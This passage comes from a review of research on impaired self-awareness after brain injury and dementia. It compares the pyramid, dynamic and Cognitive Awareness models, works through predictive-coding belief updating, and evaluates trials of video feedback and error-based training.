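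This finding fits poorly with the pyramid model but does not refute it. The model's ordering of levels rules out only patients who notice their errors while knowing nothing of their deficit. If nearly all 31 patients knew enough to be able to notice errors, any further knowledge might not affect how many they caught, and the correlation would then be close to zero. To test the ordering, researchers would have to look for patients who notice errors without any knowledge of their deficit, which a correlation does not show.

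The dynamic model also has a difficulty if the true correlation is close to zero. Patients who notice more of their lapses should, over months or years, come to know more about their deficits. No correlation would suggest that this learning seldom happens, perhaps because the injury has damaged patients' ability to update their beliefs, or that it had not yet had time to happen. A modest positive correlation would fit Toglia and Kirk's model better.

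### Whether shared methods explain the pattern

The two online measures also shared a method, since O'Keeffe and colleagues scored both against the patient's own results on short laboratory tests. They scored the questionnaires against another person's opinion of how the patient managed in everyday life, including behaviour towards other people. The measures of knowledge and online awareness therefore differed in format, subject and standard, and any of these differences could have weakened the correlation between them.

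Differences in the patients' abilities may also have strengthened the correlation between the online measures. Suppose two patients both predict that they will repeat seven digits, but one repeats seven and the other four. Although they hold the same belief, the second seems to have much poorer anticipatory awareness because his memory span is shorter. If poor attention shortened his span, it would probably also make him miss errors on the sustained-attention task. O'Keeffe and colleagues found that sustained attention was related to both kinds of online awareness.

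Attention could explain this finding in two ways. It may affect two measures that otherwise have little in common, making them correlate. Or it may be part of how online awareness works, since people have to attend to what they are doing to notice that it is going wrong. Toglia and Kirk anticipated something like the second explanation when they suggested that a patient's ability to anticipate, recognise and correct errors may depend on the severity of his cognitive deficits, whereas his knowledge of those deficits may not. Comparing patients with equally good attention would help to distinguish the explanations. If their online measures still correlated strongly, attention would not fully explain the correlation.

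A shared response format, at least, cannot explain the result, because saying "hit" after a mistake is very different from guessing how many words one will produce. But in *Awareness of activity limitations and prediction of performance*, Fischer and colleagues (2004) had already found signs that the subject of the questions matters. They asked 24 patients with brain injuries and 22 with orthopaedic disorders to predict how well they would learn a list of words and how fast they could tap a finger, and compared the patients' answers on the Patient Competency Rating Scale with staff ratings.

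The brain-injured patients overestimated their memory but not their tapping. On the questionnaire, those with head injuries overrated themselves overall and on social and emotional matters but agreed with the staff about physical abilities and basic self-care. Predictions and questionnaire answers were therefore similar at the group level, but agreement between the two measures was low, and Fischer and colleagues concluded that they might capture different aspects or levels of self-awareness.

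The low agreement may have a simpler cause. Only a few of the questionnaire's items concern memory, so a patient who overrates only his memory would have a small discrepancy score and a large prediction error. It would be fairer to compare the memory predictions with the memory questions alone. Another problem is that the orthopaedic patients rated themselves lower than the staff rated them. If people without brain damage disagree with staff in this way, a discrepancy of zero is not necessarily the right baseline for an aware patient.

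### Later studies for and against

Toglia and Goverover found four other studies in which knowledge and online awareness did not correlate. The participants had bipolar disorder (Torres and colleagues), Huntington's disease (Hergert and colleagues), frontal lobe damage (Hoerold and colleagues), or aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage (Dean and colleagues). The result is therefore not limited to head injury or to one team.

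Two studies did find a relationship between what patients know beforehand and what they notice during a task. Dockree and colleagues (2015) reported that people who overestimated their abilities in daily life tended to be less aware of their errors on laboratory tasks. This result is telling because the measures differed in subject and format, which should have made a relationship harder to find. Lahav and colleagues (2014) also found a positive correlation between knowledge and online awareness, and participants' performance was more closely related to online awareness than to knowledge.

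Some of the disagreement could arise because most studies did not assess both kinds of awareness in relation to the same activity. Toglia and Goverover count only two that did. One, by Lahav and colleagues, found a correlation. The other, Chen and Toglia (2019), studied people who had had strokes, and Toglia and Goverover cite it for finding that online awareness was more impaired than general knowledge. The two results do not conflict, because a group can do worse on one measure than on another even when the two correlate perfectly.

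Small samples could also produce the same mixture of results. If the true correlation were 0.3 in every population and each of the seven studies had included 31 people, on average two or three of them would have found a significant correlation, and two did. This is only a rough check, because the actual studies differed in size, diagnosis and method, but a weak or moderate relationship could account for both sets of results.

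Toglia and Goverover also report that the conditions seem to have different profiles. General awareness of deficits was more impaired in multiple sclerosis and bipolar disorder, while online awareness was more impaired in head injury, stroke, dementia and Huntington's disease. This apparent double dissociation is hard to interpret because the researchers used different tests for each kind of awareness and often for each disease. To say that online awareness is "more impaired", they would need to know how far uninjured people fall short on both tests, because the two scales have no common unit.

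Following patients over time would give better evidence of how knowledge and online awareness influence each other. Of the 27 studies that Toglia and Goverover group under this relation, only two were longitudinal. Most of the others measured patients at a single point, which cannot show whether noticing lapses leads to better knowledge months later.

### Which kind of awareness a questionnaire measures

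Researchers often disagree about what their measures assess. In Toglia and Goverover's scheme, a discrepancy score from a questionnaire reflects metacognitive knowledge, because the patient answers away from any task. Sigala and colleagues align this knowledge with intellectual awareness, the base of the pyramid. But *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* (Terneusen, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) places the same questionnaires at the top of the pyramid, as measures of anticipatory awareness, while also treating them as comparable to metacognitive knowledge.

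Terneusen and colleagues base their classification on a hierarchy proposed by the neuropsychologist Donald Stuss. At the lowest level, people know about and recognise a deficit. At the next, they adapt their behaviour to it, and at the highest they combine their past, present and expected future into a picture of themselves. Terneusen and colleagues argue that questionnaires require this highest level because patients have to estimate how well they will manage daily activities in the near future.

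| Measure | Toglia and Goverover | Terneusen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, compared with a relative's answers | Metacognitive knowledge | Highest level |
| Prediction just before a task | Online awareness (anticipatory) | Highest level |
| Noticing errors | Online awareness (emergent) | Lowest level if the patient reports them when asked, middle level if he changes what he does |
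| Reflecting on performance after a task | Online awareness | Highest level |

Terneusen and colleagues' view has some merit, because a patient who has not handled money since his injury may have no settled belief about whether he can, and has to imagine doing it before he can answer. But their description does not fit all the questionnaires they cover. The Patient Competency Rating Scale concerns present difficulties, and the Awareness Questionnaire concerns changes since the injury, so neither requires a forecast.

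The choice of labels changes what O'Keeffe and colleagues' results mean. In the dynamic model, the correlation of 0.009 suggests that two kinds of awareness are distinct. In Terneusen and colleagues' classification, both measures assess the same level of awareness, so the correlation suggests that at least one of them is a poor measure. The correlation of 0.717 is between measures that the classification assigns to different levels. If the classification were right, one would expect measures of the same level to correlate more strongly than these, though the intervals are too wide to rule the classification out.

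Researchers also differ on whether predictions belong to general or online awareness. Fazeli and colleagues, who studied people with HIV, counted the accuracy of predictions as part of general awareness and concluded that general awareness was more closely related to performance than online awareness was. Most researchers count predictions as online awareness, and the same data might have supported a different conclusion if classified that way. The boundary is hard to draw because people use their stored beliefs to make predictions. Researchers also differ on how to classify the Self-Regulation Skills Interview, in which patients describe how they anticipate and recognise their difficulties. Kersey and colleagues used it to measure online awareness, and Toglia and colleagues used it to measure general awareness. Toglia and Goverover defend the second use by arguing that a person can give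 the right answers in an interview and still fail to apply them during a task.

The term anosognosia is also hard to place in the dynamic model. *Metacognitive Treatment in Acquired Brain Injury and Its Applicability to Aphasia*, a systematic review, equates it with deficient metacognitive knowledge. But a patient who tries to raise a paralysed arm and does not notice that it hasn't moved has also missed an error during a task. The worst score on the usual scale for unawareness of paralysis requires this kind of failure.

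Even Sigala and colleagues, who explain that the dynamic model has no fixed order, later call it "this hierarchical account" and recommend it for staging patients. Readers comparing studies can avoid much of this confusion by ignoring the labels and checking when the researchers asked their question, what activity it concerned and what they scored the answer against. For example, Fischer and colleagues' "awareness of activity limitations" and part of O'Keeffe and colleagues' "metacognitive knowledge" both come from the Patient Competency Rating Scale.

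## Models of how self-knowledge is compared with performance and updated

In Toglia and Kirk's dynamic model, patients who keep noticing lapses eventually change their beliefs about themselves. The model leaves out the steps in between, so it cannot explain why some patients notice repeated lapses without changing those beliefs. Researchers working on memory loss and dementia have proposed models that break the process into parts. If the parts are real, patients should differ according to which part is damaged.

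### Schacter's DICE model

*Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness* (Schacter, 1990) set out the Dissociable Interactions and Conscious Experience (DICE) model to explain how people can have knowledge without being aware of it. For example, people with severe amnesia can learn to program a computer with months of practice, though some start each session with no memory of ever having used one.

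In DICE, separate modules process words, spatial layout and other kinds of information, and an episodic memory system records the time and place of recent events. The output of these systems can change what people do without their knowing. For example, a word they saw an hour ago may come to mind more readily even though they do not remember seeing it. They become aware of the output only if it also activates a conscious awareness system, which passes information to an executive system in the frontal lobes. The executive system starts deliberate actions and monitors complex mental activity.

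The awareness system responds only to strong output, and an idle module's output is too weak. If an injury damages a module and cuts its connection to the awareness system, no strong output arrives, just as if the module were idle, so the patient has no sign that anything is wrong. The patient would be unaware of that deficit only, much as some of Jehkonen and colleagues' stroke patients were unaware of their neglect but aware of their weakness. Damage to a general monitoring system would have wider effects. Schacter suggested checking whether patients who miss their memory failures also miss other kinds of error, a question that researchers had hardly investigated.

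He also considered a simpler explanation, that amnesic patients are unaware of their memory loss because they forget about it. But severe amnesia alone does not seem to be enough to cause this unawareness. One patient with dense amnesia after encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, said that things "don't seem to impress themselves on my mind". Another man, who suddenly and temporarily lost his memory in the bath, immediately asked whether he was going mad. He had no time to learn about the deficit from repeated failures, so he must have noticed it as he tried to remember.

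Amnesia may still help keep a patient unaware of a deficit. Schacter accompanied a man with early Alzheimer's disease on two rounds of golf. The man was only dimly aware of his memory problem. After one hole, Schacter asked him where he had just hit his putts. The man could not say, and exclaimed that his memory must be "a complete mess". A few minutes later, having forgotten the incident, he said he had only a slight problem and it was nothing to worry about.

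DICE does not explain the golfer's case well. He was aware of the failure, since it shocked him, but it did not change his opinion of his memory for long. DICE has no component that stores a person's opinion of their own abilities, so it cannot represent a conflict between that opinion and a failure.

Schacter also knew of no unequivocal case to test the model's prediction that a patient whose memories are intact but cut off from awareness should be unaware of his memory deficit. The best-studied candidate was K.C., who had profound amnesia after a head injury. He learned to program a computer without remembering that he had ever used one, yet he was substantially aware of his memory disorder. This is compatible with DICE if the injury destroyed his episodic memory rather than merely disconnecting it. His case does show that a person can be unaware of what he has learned and still know that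 he cannot remember.

### The Cognitive Awareness Model, step by step

Agnew and Morris proposed the Cognitive Awareness Model in 1998 to explain why unawareness takes such different forms in Alzheimer's disease, and Morris and Mograbi later revised it. Unlike DICE, it includes a personal database of what a person knows about his own abilities. A comparator within the central executive, the group of processes that controls attention and working memory, checks his current performance against this database. When it detects a mismatch, a metacognitive awareness system produces what *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)* quotes as "a phenomenological sense of awareness of failure". An updating process revises the database.

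Suppose the sales manager, a few weeks after his crash, still believes that he has an excellent memory. At breakfast he promises to ring the plumber. At six his wife asks what the plumber said.

Her question and his failure to call are the incoming information about his performance. The comparator checks this information against his database, which contains the belief that he remembers what he has promised to do, and detects a mismatch. The mismatch reaches the metacognitive awareness system, and he realises with some embarrassment that he forgot. The mismatch also revises the belief in his database, though one lapse may change it only slightly. When his therapist asks about his memory the next morning, he draws on the revised belief and says that his memory has been poor.

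Descriptions of the model differ on how the later steps are related. Sigala and colleagues describe the mismatch as reaching awareness before the database changes. In *Multi-modal Neuroimaging Phenotyping of Mnemonic Anosognosia in the Aging Brain*, the output of the comparison lets the database change, and a mismatch also goes to the awareness system. Only the second arrangement would let a person's opinion of himself change without his consciously noticing a failure. Later versions of the model also include an implicit route, through which failures the patient doesn't explicitly know about can still affect his behaviour and feelings.

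A systematic review, *Anosognosia in dementia with Lewy bodies*, describes separate modules for comparing self-knowledge with performance in vision, movement and other domains. This would help to explain why people with Alzheimer's disease may acknowledge difficulties in one domain but not another. According to *The use of virtual reality as a perspective-taking manipulation to improve self-awareness*, memory is the cognitive difficulty they most often fail to recognise. A single comparator could produce such differences only if the information it received, or the beliefs it checked that information against, were better in some domains than in others.

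### What happens when each part fails

Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, distinguish executive, mnemonic and primary anosognosia according to what has gone wrong.

In executive anosognosia, the comparator fails. At six the manager agrees that he promised to ring the plumber and that he hasn't done so, but he does not connect either fact with his belief that his memory is excellent. In the pyramid model, he lacks emergent awareness. He may still have some intellectual awareness if his wife and therapist have often told him that his memory is poor, because he can store what they say without detecting any mismatch himself.

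In mnemonic anosognosia, the comparator works but the database does not keep the result. At six the manager is dismayed and says his memory is terrible. By bedtime he has forgotten the episode and tells his wife his memory is as good as ever. Schacter's golfer fits this description closely. The pyramid model rules out this profile of emergent awareness without intellectual awareness, but the Cognitive Awareness Model predicts it.

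Lenzoni and colleagues define primary anosognosia as a breakdown in connections that impairs either the integration of incoming information or its control from higher levels. On the simplest reading, the comparator and the database both work, but the signal of failure never reaches awareness. The manager would look blank when his wife mentioned the plumber, and reminding him of his promise would make no difference. A clinician would struggle to distinguish him from a patient with executive anosognosia, since neither reacts to the lapse. Tests of planning and mental flexibility might help, because a patient with only a broken connection could do well on them.

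The sequence can also fail at either end, even when every part of the self-monitoring system is intact. At the start, the manager would have no information about his lapse if nobody asked about the plumber and the leak had stopped. At the end, he might know that his memory is poor but be unable to say so because of a language impairment, or unwilling to because of embarrassment, and an interviewer could wrongly class him as unaware.

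Amnesic patients who know about their amnesia are a problem for the idea of mnemonic anosognosia. If updating the database depends on memory, a man with dense amnesia should keep the opinion of himself that he held before the damage. He might learn of his amnesia slowly through repetition, as amnesic patients learn computer skills, but that cannot explain the man in the bath. More likely, such patients do not need the database. When a doctor asks about his memory, the patient can try to recall the morning, fail, and answer that his memory is poor.

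The golfer could also have tested himself when Schacter asked him the second time, but he seems to have answered from his stored opinion. Mnemonic anosognosia may therefore occur only when the patient both fails to store the lapse and fails to test himself when asked. Schacter thought that people with extensive frontal damage might not monitor their memory spontaneously. If he was right, some unawareness that looks mnemonic is partly executive.

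### The petrified self

A patient who cannot update his self-knowledge keeps an opinion of himself that used to be accurate. In 2009 Mograbi, Brown and Morris called this the "petrified self". They were describing Alzheimer's disease, in which damage to the hippocampus and related structures prevents people from storing new information about their abilities, while long-established knowledge about themselves survives. A sales manager with the same problem after a crash would still describe himself as he was before it.

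The most direct evidence that Lenzoni and colleagues cite is a study in which people with Alzheimer's disease estimated their performance before a test, after it and again an hour later. Their estimates were more accurate after the test, but an hour later they were as inaccurate as before it. The patients had registered how they did and then forgotten it, as the mnemonic account predicts. Other studies found that people with Alzheimer's disease generally retrieve older memories better than recent ones, which fits the mnemonic account but does not show that patients rely on older memories when they judge their present abilities.

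Unawareness in Alzheimer's disease probably involves more than faulty storage. In two studies, people with the disease judged their memory for individual items poorly, though they could make or adjust sensible estimates of their overall performance. Brain imaging has also linked their unawareness to the frontal lobes, which suggests an executive component. Sigala and colleagues therefore use the term "petrified self" for a failure to update self-knowledge, which could come from either a faulty comparator or faulty storage.

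The metaphor also exaggerates how fixed patients' self-knowledge is. Lenzoni and colleagues point out that people with mild Alzheimer's disease can use their memories to reflect on the continuity of their lives, and that in one study they worried more than healthy people about changes in that continuity. Patients whose self-knowledge was wholly outdated would have no reason to worry about such changes.

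Amanzio, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *Executive Dysfunction and Reduced Self-Awareness in Patients With Neurological Disorders*, argue that the Cognitive Awareness Model, including the failure to update self-knowledge, also applies to frontotemporal dementia and acquired brain injury. They reviewed eight studies of Alzheimer's disease and its early stages, but only one of frontotemporal dementia and one of brain injury. In the frontotemporal study, brain scans of 67 patients showed that those less aware of their difficulties with practical activities had more shrinkage in the medial prefrontal cortex. The brain-injury study described one patient who remained unaware of their deficits after a stroke in the right anterior cingulate cortex.

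The eight studies do not test the petrified self directly either. As Amanzio and colleagues describe them, the studies mostly related poor awareness to executive test scores, brain changes, caregiver burden or the need for help at home, and did not examine whether patients learned something about their abilities and then lost it. They are evidence that unawareness often accompanies executive problems in Alzheimer's disease, but the one-hour study provides more evidence about updating than all eight combined.

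Amanzio and colleagues included only one study of brain injury partly because they searched for "reduced awareness", whereas researchers on brain injury usually write "impaired self-awareness". A two-part review of traumatic brain injury that Dromer, Kheloufi and Azouvi published the following year included 95 studies. Sigala and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Robertson and Schmitter-Edgecombe for the finding that even patients with brain injury who can regulate themselves accurately in the moment tend to revert to their earlier beliefs. This resembles the pattern in Alzheimer's disease, but researchers on brain injury have not systematically separated failures of comparison from failures of storage.

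### Updating as a weighted average

The Cognitive Awareness Model does not specify how much a mismatch should change the database. In 2024, Mograbi and colleagues offered an answer by describing self-awareness in terms of predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly makes predictions and revises them when they are wrong. The size of each revision depends on precision, a measure of reliability that is higher when an estimate varies less.

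Sigala and colleagues describe this process in words. The standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates of the same quantity is:

new belief = old belief + weight × (evidence − old belief)

weight = evidence precision ÷ (evidence precision + prior precision)

The prior precision is the precision of the old belief. Precision is defined as 1 divided by the variance, but only the ratio of the two precisions affects the result.

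Suppose the manager believes he carries out 90 per cent of his errands, so his old belief is 0.9. This week he managed three out of ten, so the evidence is 0.3. If the prior precision is 10 and the evidence precision is 2, the weight on the evidence is 2 ÷ 12, or one sixth. The gap between evidence and belief is −0.6, and one sixth of that is −0.1, so his new belief is 0.80 and he still expects to carry out eight errands out of ten. If the evidence precision is also 10, the weight is one half and his belief falls to 0.60.

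A very confident belief has the same effect as weak evidence, as the third row of this table shows.

| | Prior precision | Evidence precision | Weight | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 10 | 2 | 1/6 | 0.80 |
| Strong evidence | 10 | 10 | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| Strong evidence, entrenched belief | 50 | 10 | 1/6 | 0.80 |

Two patients may therefore end up with the same belief for different reasons. One gives little weight to his own errors, and the other holds his opinion of himself too firmly. A clinician could try to tell them apart by giving them evidence from another source. Suppose that the next week their wives keep a tally, which again shows three errands out of ten, and that both men's brains give it a precision of 10. Precisions add up as evidence accumulates, so before this tally the first man's belief has a precision of 12 and the second man's has a precision of 60. After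 the tally, the first man's belief falls from 0.80 to 0.57, but the second man's falls only to 0.73.

A low weight slows learning without stopping it. If the first man relied only on his own weak evidence and got the same result every week, his belief would reach 0.60 after five weeks, the level strong evidence would have produced in one week. For his belief to stay at 0.9 for years, he would have to give his errors no weight or lose each revision. The formula has no term for forgetting, so predictive coding needs something like the Cognitive Awareness Model's storage step to explain the golfer's case. In mnemonic anosognosia, the manager's belief might fall to 0.60 on Friday and return to 0.9 by Monday, so the same result would be surprising again.

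The numbers in these examples are invented, and a real patient has many beliefs about himself, not one. Mograbi and colleagues' framework is also much broader than the formula, covering six processes that range from sensing the state of one's body to autobiographical memory. Sigala and colleagues note that most studies have examined these processes separately rather than looking at how they interact. They add that the theory does not specify which prefrontal circuits carry out the comparison, or how the brain sets the precisions.

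### Does awareness depend on executive function?

If the comparator is part of the central executive, people with poor executive functions should tend to be less aware of their deficits. These functions include working memory, inhibition (suppressing inappropriate responses), and switching between ways of doing things. Dromer and colleagues found 15 studies of traumatic brain injury that examined this link, and 12 reported a significant relationship. The relationship was most consistent for inhibition and working memory.

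Sigala and colleagues infer from the other three studies that a faulty comparator is neither necessary nor sufficient for impaired awareness. The mnemonic route supports the claim that it is not necessary, because a patient with a good comparator can still fail to store what it detects. Showing that it is not sufficient would require patients with faulty comparators who still judge themselves accurately. Such patients may exist, for instance because a relative has told them about their deficits, but three studies without a significant correlation do not show that they do.

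Small samples could explain the three exceptions and the mixed results on knowledge and online awareness. If each study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real link, 12 of the 15 would find it on average. But a study that compares several executive tests with several measures of awareness has many chances to find a significant correlation by luck, so the 12 positive results may overstate the link.

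Injury severity could also produce the correlation. In the same review, eight of ten studies found that people with more severe injuries were less aware, and severe injuries also tend to impair executive functions more. Villalobos and colleagues found that inhibition and mental flexibility on admission to a rehabilitation programme predicted awareness at discharge. This is better evidence than a correlation measured at one time, but severity might explain it too.

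The results also depend on how researchers measure awareness. Bogod and colleagues found that scores on the Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview correlated with working memory, inhibition and flexibility, while discrepancy scores correlated only weakly with executive tests. Sigala and colleagues report that, across the literature, the ability to detect errors has the most consistent link with awareness. The comparator model predicts this link, but the evidence is partly circular because noticing one's errors is itself a kind of awareness. Standard executive tests, by contrast, may require little of the self-monitoring that the model describes, because the examiner sets the task and keeps the patient to it.

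### Sigala and colleagues' proposal

Sigala and colleagues (2026) propose that executive problems and impaired awareness occur together because both depend on the same flexible neurons in the prefrontal cortex. They combine predictive coding with adaptive coding, John Duncan's 2001 theory that prefrontal neurons adapt to represent whatever matters for the current task. In monkeys, for example, the same neuron may respond to different visual features in different tasks.

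In their proposal, prefrontal neurons represent information about a person's own abilities when the situation requires self-monitoring, and prediction errors determine how that information changes. Prefrontal damage would make these representations less accurate and harder to revise, and would also impair working memory and flexibility. The comparator in the Cognitive Awareness Model would then be a function that prefrontal neurons perform when a task requires it, rather than a separate component.

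The proposal may also explain why a patient can admit to a failure without drawing a general conclusion. When Wójcik and colleagues taught monkeys a new rule, prefrontal activity was broad and unstructured at first, became more selective as the monkeys learned the rule, and grew more abstract once they could apply it to new material. Sigala and colleagues suggest that patients may learn about their own deficits in similar stages. On this account, some brain-injured patients never get beyond the early stage, so they can recognise that they forgot the plumber without forming the general belief that they forget errands. But the monkeys had healthy brains and were learning about external stimuli rather than themselves.

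Sigala and colleagues say that researchers have not directly tested these claims in people with brain injury. Among other things, they predict that the brain gives more weight to errors when a person has to explicitly evaluate himself, when the outcome matters to him, or when the gap between prediction and result is large. The prediction about large gaps goes beyond the simple formula, in which the weight depends only on the two precisions, so a larger gap changes the belief more but always by the same fraction of the gap. Researchers could test this prediction by giving patients feedback that differs from their predictions by varying amounts and checking whether that fraction increases with the gap.

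Another prediction is that improving executive function should improve awareness. In a trial with 98 people with head injuries, a training programme improved executive function but not awareness. Sigala and colleagues suggest that training without self-monitoring exercises the neurons on other kinds of information, which may not benefit self-knowledge. They acknowledge that this explanation is untested and does not add support for their theory. The explanation also weakens the prediction, because either result of such a trial would fit unless the researchers specified beforehand how much self-monitoring the training required.

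## What feedback and training change

If noticing errors and knowing about a deficit are separate abilities, a treatment could improve one and leave the other unchanged. Treatment trials can therefore test the models in a way that correlational studies cannot, because researchers intervene and measure the effects.

The pyramid model puts knowledge of a deficit first. It predicts that a man who denies his memory loss will not learn to notice lapses as symptoms until he accepts that his memory is poor, and that he will stop noticing them if he goes back to denying it. Toglia and Kirk's dynamic model predicts that he will first notice more during a task and later change his beliefs, after repeated surprises. It also predicts that gains will carry over best to tasks that resemble the training.

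The Cognitive Awareness Model's predictions depend on whether the comparator or the storage of its results has failed. The table compares them with the other two models' predictions.

| Result of training | Pyramid model | Dynamic model | Cognitive Awareness Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices more errors, knowledge unchanged | Possible only if he already knew of the deficit | Expected at first | Possible if storage is faulty |
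| Knows more, notices no more errors | Possible | Possible | Expected if the comparator is faulty |
| Both improve, then the knowledge disappears | Noticing should disappear too | Possible, but noticing should rebuild the knowledge | Expected if storage is faulty |

Trials usually report group averages, which hide these patterns. If half the patients improved only at noticing their errors and the other half only in their knowledge of their deficits, the averages would make it seem that patients generally improved in both.

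### Watching oneself cook

*Feedback interventions for impaired self-awareness following brain injury*, a 2011 review by Schmidt, Lannin and colleagues, pooled three randomised trials with 62 people in total. Feedback improved awareness by 0.64 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 1.16, so the true effect could have been anywhere from negligible to very large.

Schmidt, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *Student Prize-Winning Abstracts 2013*, report a trial in which 54 people with traumatic brain injury and impaired self-awareness prepared a meal four times. The trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, *Improving self-awareness in people with brain injury using video-feedback* (2009), specified one-hour sessions over four to six weeks, with a choice of spaghetti bolognese or pizza. One group watched a recording of the session with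 the therapist and discussed it, a second only discussed the session, and a third had no feedback beyond the experience of cooking.

The video group made 19.7 fewer errors than the discussion group (95% interval 9.2 to 30.1) and 12.4 fewer than the experience-only group (1.8 to 23.0). People who only discussed their cooking therefore made about seven more errors than people who just cooked. The intervals are so wide that this gap could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to think that telling patients about their mistakes is enough.

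Schmidt and colleagues used the number of errors to measure online awareness, which is questionable. Suppose a man makes 50 errors and catches 10 himself. After training, he makes 30 and catches 6. He cooks better, but he still notices only one error in five. Video feedback may simply be a good way to teach someone a recipe. The registered plan was to record separately the errors that patients corrected and those the therapist had to correct, which comes closer to measuring what patients notice.

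The trial measured metacognitive knowledge as a secondary outcome, using the Awareness Questionnaire. Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues (2017), several of whom had worked on the trial, cite it in *Do People With Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Benefit From Making Errors?* as evidence that feedback can also update patients' knowledge of their impairments.

The gains in cooking lasted for at least two months. *Maintenance of treatment effects of an occupation-based intervention with video feedback* (2015) followed up 32 participants eight to ten weeks after their last session. The video group still made 20.6 fewer errors than the discussion group and 14.4 fewer than the experience-only group. But 22 of the original 54 participants were missing, and the test was again meal preparation, so the follow-up provides little evidence about whether patients became more aware in other situations.

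### Making mistakes or avoiding them

Therapists disagree about whether patients should make mistakes during training. In errorless learning, the therapist prevents mistakes by demonstrating each step and guiding the patient through it. This works well for teaching specific skills to people with severe memory impairments, but it leaves them no errors to notice. Error-based learning lets patients make mistakes and teaches them to notice and correct their own errors.

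Ownsworth and colleagues compared the two methods in 54 adults with severe traumatic brain injuries, 27 in each group. Everyone had eight weekly 90-minute sessions at home. In the first four they learned to cook a stir-fry, and in the rest they worked on activities related to their own goals, such as running errands in a shopping centre.

In the error-based group, the therapist first made deliberate cooking mistakes for the patient to correct. The patient then predicted where he would go wrong at each step. When he made a mistake, the therapist waited up to ten seconds, then asked whether he could stop and check his progress, and gave a specific hint only if that failed. Before the final stir-fry, he watched parts of the previous session on video.

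Afterwards, participants baked a chocolate cake and made an omelette, a new task that resembled the training. They also did a task unlike the training, planning a route on a zoo map while following a set of rules. The table gives each group's average, adjusted for differences at the start. The awareness score is the caregiver's rating on the Awareness Questionnaire minus the patient's, so a negative number means that the patient rated himself higher than the caregiver did.

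| Measure | Error-based | Errorless | Advantage of error-based (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking errors after training | 36.25 | 42.57 | 6.3 (1.0 to 11.7) |
| Zoo map score after training | 1.75 | 0.66 | 1.1 (−0.9 to 3.1) |
| Awareness score after training | −5.77 | −10.12 | 4.4 (0.1 to 8.6) |
| Awareness score six months later | −7.21 | −6.31 | −0.9 (−4.6 to 2.8) |

The error-based group made about 15 per cent fewer errors on the new cooking task but was not significantly better on the zoo map. The dynamic model predicts this pattern, though the interval for the map is wide enough to include a real benefit. The cooking task was again scored by errors made, so it is uncertain how much of the difference came from noticing errors.

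On the Awareness Questionnaire, the average score for all participants before training was about −10.4. The errorless group stayed near that score, while the error-based group closed nearly half the gap to zero. This suggests that practice in catching mistakes improved patients' self-awareness, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval barely excludes zero, and Ownsworth and colleagues tested ten outcomes without correcting for multiple tests. They also recruited fewer than half of the 123 participants they had planned for.

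The awareness score also depends on caregivers' ratings. After training, caregivers of the error-based group rated the patients' competence about four points higher on the Patient Competency Rating Scale than caregivers of the errorless group. Some of the gain in the awareness score may therefore have come from caregivers who saw patients managing better, while the patients' opinions of themselves stayed the same. Reporting the two sets of ratings separately would show whether this happened.

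Six months later the groups no longer differed in awareness. The error-based group had kept about two thirds of its gain, and the groups converged mainly because the errorless group improved, from −10.12 to −6.31. Natural recovery may be part of the reason. In a study of 149 people reported alongside Schmidt's trial, Richardson, Ponsford and McKay found larger gaps between patients' and relatives' ratings at three and six months after a head injury than at later points, and some of Ownsworth and colleagues' participants had been injured only four months earlier. Thirteen people had also dropped out by the six-month follow-up, and the analysis used their last known scores, which may understate change. The follow-up did not include the cooking test.

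The trial's results are consistent with all three models. Performance and self-knowledge both improved, but Ownsworth and colleagues did not examine whether the patients who improved most at cooking gained the most self-knowledge. The trial also cannot show that making errors caused the improvement, because the error-based group had more practice in recalling the steps from memory.

More recent guidance still favours feedback. According to Sigala and colleagues, the INCOG 2.0 guidelines for rehabilitation after traumatic brain injury (2023) give Level A support to feedback aimed specifically at self-awareness, and prefer video to verbal feedback alone. Level A requires at least one meta-analysis, systematic review or adequately powered trial, so a review of small trials can be enough. The guidelines do not recommend executive training as a way to improve awareness, which is consistent with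 the trial of 98 people in which executive function improved but awareness did not. They also state that a patient may monitor his memory well but his reasoning badly, and so need separate work on each. In 2025, Eliav and colleagues reviewed treatment in the early months after injury. They also preferred feedback combined with analysis of the patient's performance, but judged the evidence too poor for firm recommendations.

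### Seeing one's own paralysis

There is much less evidence about treating unawareness of paralysis. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) found nine studies since 2006, with 24 patients in total and no randomised trials.

Three of the studies used video. In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues showed one patient a replay of their own attempts to move. The patient's awareness of the paralysis returned at once and lasted. Besharati and colleagues (2015) treated two more people. One, soon after a stroke, had several sessions, first on the arm and then on the leg. The other, at a chronic stage, had a single session that included watching another person. Both improved immediately, but the gains did not automatically spread to other kinds of difficulty. In 2024, Allum and colleagues described a fourth patient, who improved dramatically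 and then relapsed.

Fotopoulou and colleagues propose that a replay lets patients judge themselves from outside and after the event, bypassing the faulty monitoring of their own movements. In terms of the Cognitive Awareness Model, the comparison still works when the evidence arrives by another route, and a lasting change means that storage works too. Sigala and colleagues instead expect feedback to have more effect during a task, because the brain's representation of the performance fades afterwards. Schmidt's trial does not distinguish between these views, since both the video and the discussion came after the cooking. Showing patients the same recording either immediately or the next day would be a fairer test.

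Moro and colleagues (2015) had four patients in the chronic stage of a right-hemisphere stroke attempt actions that their paralysis made impossible and analyse the failures. The patients' awareness improved. Kim and colleagues conclude that video and error-based training have more durable effects than treatments for neglect. They may be right, but their conclusion rests on four patients for each method, and one of the four who watched videos relapsed.

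The 2009 case of a patient who recovered the capacity to recognise their paralysis while watching a video is enough to refute the general claim that the injury destroys this capacity. But single cases cannot show how often the treatment works, and successes are more likely to be published than failures. Spontaneous recovery is also hard to rule out, because unawareness of paralysis often clears in the first weeks after a stroke. Besharati and colleagues' chronic patient is therefore better evidence for the treatment than their acute one.

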